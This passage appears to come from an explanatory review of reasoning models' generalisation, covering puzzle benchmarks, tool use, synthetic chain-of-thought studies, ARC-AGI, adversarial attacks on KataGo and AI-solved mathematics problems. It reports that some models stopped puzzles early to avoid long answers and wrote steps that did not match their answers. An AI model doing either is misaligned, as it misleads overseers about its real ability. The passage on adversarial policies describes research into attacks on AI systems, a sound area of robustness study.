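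In the most relevant robot-style result, adding a second level of planning nearly doubled success on the longest routes through simulated mazes that were absent from the training data. Both versions planned, so the result compares ways of planning and doesn't show whether a policy trained on the same recordings would have done as well. A direct test would train a policy and a world model on the same recordings, give both the same picture of the goal, and measure each in familiar and new rooms.

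### Puzzles that get longer

Reasoning models make the on/off test easier, since some developers offer the same model with and without written thinking. Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both modes, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on. They used four puzzles, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

The best-known puzzle for such tests is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The rules stay the same as disks are added, so larger stacks test only how well the system handles greater difficulty.

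In puzzle tests by Shojaee and colleagues, non-thinking models matched or beat thinking models on small puzzles while using fewer tokens. Thinking models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored almost zero on large ones. As puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, the thinking models began to write less, although they had plenty of their 64,000 tokens left. Accuracy collapsed at about the same size even when the prompt included the solution method. Claude made more than 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with 10 disks, but went wrong after about four moves in a River Crossing puzzle that needs only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles because these are rare on the web.

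The paper quickly drew objections. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people cross a river under a rule about who may be left together, have no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, yet the models received zero for failing these puzzles. For the Tower of Hanoi, Lawsen argued that the models had run into length limits. At roughly 10 tokens per move, the list of moves grows as follows:

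| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

A limit of 64,000 tokens therefore rules out 13 disks, but the models failed at about eight. Lawsen accepts this and says that the models stopped early to avoid long answers, citing an output that gives this reason. Several models succeeded almost every time when the prompt instead requested a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, but Lawsen ran only a few trials.

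*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Given only solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model solved some with 100 pairs and up to 200 moves. It struggled with smaller puzzles that had four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. For the Tower of Hanoi, the study asked for a few moves at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still broke down at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks and often moving back and forth endlessly.

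In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) let a model make each move through a tool and see the resulting position, but this did not delay the collapse either. The River Crossing result therefore came largely from a fault in the test, while the Tower of Hanoi result reflects a real weakness of 2025 models in carrying out a long procedure exactly.

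### What changes when the model can run code

Stronger models still had this weakness in 2026. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, built a puzzle from random rules so that no model could have seen it in training. Each rule has an on/off switch and uses three of 12 other bits. A rule fires if its switch is on and its three bits are all 1, and the output is 1 if an odd number of rules fire.

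At each step, the model receives the rules found so far and 32 new examples, and has to identify the three bits of the next rule from 220 possible answers. For each example, it can work out which known rules fire, cancel their effect on the output, and see what remains. This method is simple, but with 127 known rules and half the switches on, it takes about 2,000 small checks. A model that does each check correctly 99.9% of the time would get through all of them without a mistake only about 13% of the time.

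Koplow and colleagues gave the task to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 at high reasoning effort, with and without the ability to write and run code. The table shows correct answers out of completed attempts.

| Known rules | GPT-5.6 Sol, no code | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Opus 4.8, no code | Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
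| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Success depended on running the code. The researchers let two smaller models solve one step with code, left the successful program in view, and then asked for the next step without letting them run the program. Both models did no better than chance, even with three attempts to revise.

These results explain why Su and colleagues' tool did not help. Their model still had to choose every move, whereas a program carries out thousands of steps after the model has described the procedure once. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) describes a related effect in small networks trained to use an outside memory or a search command. On one graph task, these networks handled 1,000 nodes, more than they had seen in training. When problems were unfamiliar because they were harder, the most effective slow part was a language model that passed the exact work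 to an ordinary program.

However, the task is narrow, since it has one known method and the prompt contains every fact the model needs. Code would help less with a puzzle whose rules the model has yet to work out.

### New combinations of familiar steps

Researchers outside the companies that build large models do not know exactly what those models were trained on, so they cannot be sure which combinations are new to a model. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training language models from scratch on artificial data. The models ranged from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters.

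The task applied two operations to short strings of letters. The first replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The second moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models learned to write out the intermediate string and then the answer. They trained on replacing twice, replacing then moving, and moving then replacing. They were tested on moving twice, which turns APPLE into PLEAP.

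The models were right every time on new strings with familiar combinations, but only 0.01% of the time on the new combination. Their written steps were correct in every case, but the answers did not follow from them. Models trained only on replacing letters and then moving them were also tested on the reverse order, and all of their answers were right while all of their written steps were wrong. The order does not affect the result, since APPLE becomes CCYRN either way, so the models could repeat the familiar procedure and still get the right answer. Designers who judge a reasoning model by its written steps can therefore overestimate or underestimate its accuracy.

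The researchers also prove a bound on the error in a new setting:

test error ≤ training error + 2*B*Δ + a term that shrinks as the training set grows

Here *B* is the largest possible loss on one case, and Δ measures how far apart the training and test distributions are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. If *B* is 1 and Δ is 0.05, the change of setting adds at most 0.1 to the error. When the test contains only combinations that never occur in training, Δ is 1 and the bound exceeds the largest possible error, so any error is consistent with it. A collapse is therefore possible under the theorem, but the evidence that it happens comes from the experiments.

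The models learned the new combination quickly when only about 15 in every 100,000 examples contained it. This is a partial success under Goyal and Bengio's broader definition, which counts performance after a few examples. The models also failed on strings of three or five letters after training on strings of four, and inserting one random token in the question hurt performance more than deleting or changing one.

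Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-14B showed similar trends after extra training on the same data. But all of these models learned the operations from a very narrow set of examples. General reasoning models have trained on far more varied material, and their results on ARC-AGI suggest that this variety matters.

### ARC-AGI against the human baseline

Each coloured-grid puzzle in ARC-AGI has a new rule built from familiar ideas such as symmetry, counting and containment. According to Joffe and Eliasmith (2025), in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, humans score an estimated 85% on the first version, at least one of two experts solved each task, and GPT-3 scored zero.

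Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% on that version, above the human estimate. Explicit two-system designs have done much worse. Joffe and Eliasmith's solver uses fast similarity judgements (which they compare to System 1) to guide a search for a short program (their System 2). It solved 10.8% of the training puzzles and 3.0% of the evaluation puzzles. It did far better on simpler sets, scoring 83.1% on a version with only one row of cells.

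A single language model that reasons in text therefore handles new rules better than a system with separate parts built for the purpose. But the systems differ greatly in size and training, so comparing their scores doesn't show how much the slow part adds. Running one model on the same hidden puzzles at several levels of reasoning, and reporting the cost of each, would measure this better.

### Inputs chosen to cause failure

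An opponent that looks for cases a system handles badly tests it more harshly than a random sample of new cases does. The main experiment in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, cited earlier, trained opponents to beat KataGo. They won most of their games even when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level. They won by luring it into blunders, though they played too poorly to beat ordinary players. More search made the attack less effective but did not stop it.

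The result shows that a strong system may not be robust. Search had made KataGo much better against normal opponents, but the network that guided the search misjudged a kind of position that normal games almost never produce. Designers can test for this by measuring how often attacks succeed at several thinking times, letting the attacker adapt to each one. A failed attack on the fast part alone is little evidence about the full system, and an attack trained against one thinking time may be weaker than one trained against another.

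### Open problems in mathematics

The strongest evidence that reasoning models can do more than repeat familiar patterns comes from mathematics. In 2026, AI systems solved several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. On 8 September, OpenAI released *Finite time blowup for Navier-Stokes*, a manuscript that presents a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The manuscript concludes that a smooth three-dimensional flow governed by the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down after a finite time. Koplow and colleagues cite this reported solution as a sign that reasoning models can reason beyond their training data to some extent, although in their own experiments this ability fails as depth increases.

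Leaked test questions cannot explain this success, because no training set could have contained the answer to an open problem. A model can also prove a hard theorem and still fail to carry out 2,000 simple checks without running a program. A research proof may need an unusual idea but only a manageable number of steps, and the model can use a program for long calculations.

Mathematics suits slow reasoning partly because people and programs can check proofs. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a formal proof. With a reliable checker, a system that rarely succeeds can still be useful, because it needs only one success. An unreliable checker removes this advantage. Suppose a system produces a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts and the checker accepts 1% of wrong proofs. Then 10,000 attempts yield about 10 correct proofs and about 100 wrong ones that the checker accepts.

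An open problem is harder than the training problems and requires a new combination of ideas, but the laws of logic stay the same. The slow part has an exact model, just as AlphaZero has the exact rules of chess, so more search cannot exploit errors in it. A robot in a new kitchen may have an inaccurate model, and more search can then favor plans that only work because of the model's errors.

Finally, a failed attempt wastes only computation. A system can discard thousands of bad proofs and keep the one that passes, and reports usually cover the problems it solved. An agent that acts in the world often gets one attempt and cannot discard its failures. Success on open problems therefore does not show how often a system would succeed on arbitrary unfamiliar cases. It also does not measure the drop in performance, because nobody has published the same system's results on those problems with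 its reasoning switched off.

Software test suites and a live feed of road closures offer some of these advantages. But a program can pass its tests and still be wrong, and the commuter's machine can check a predicted travel time only by driving the route.
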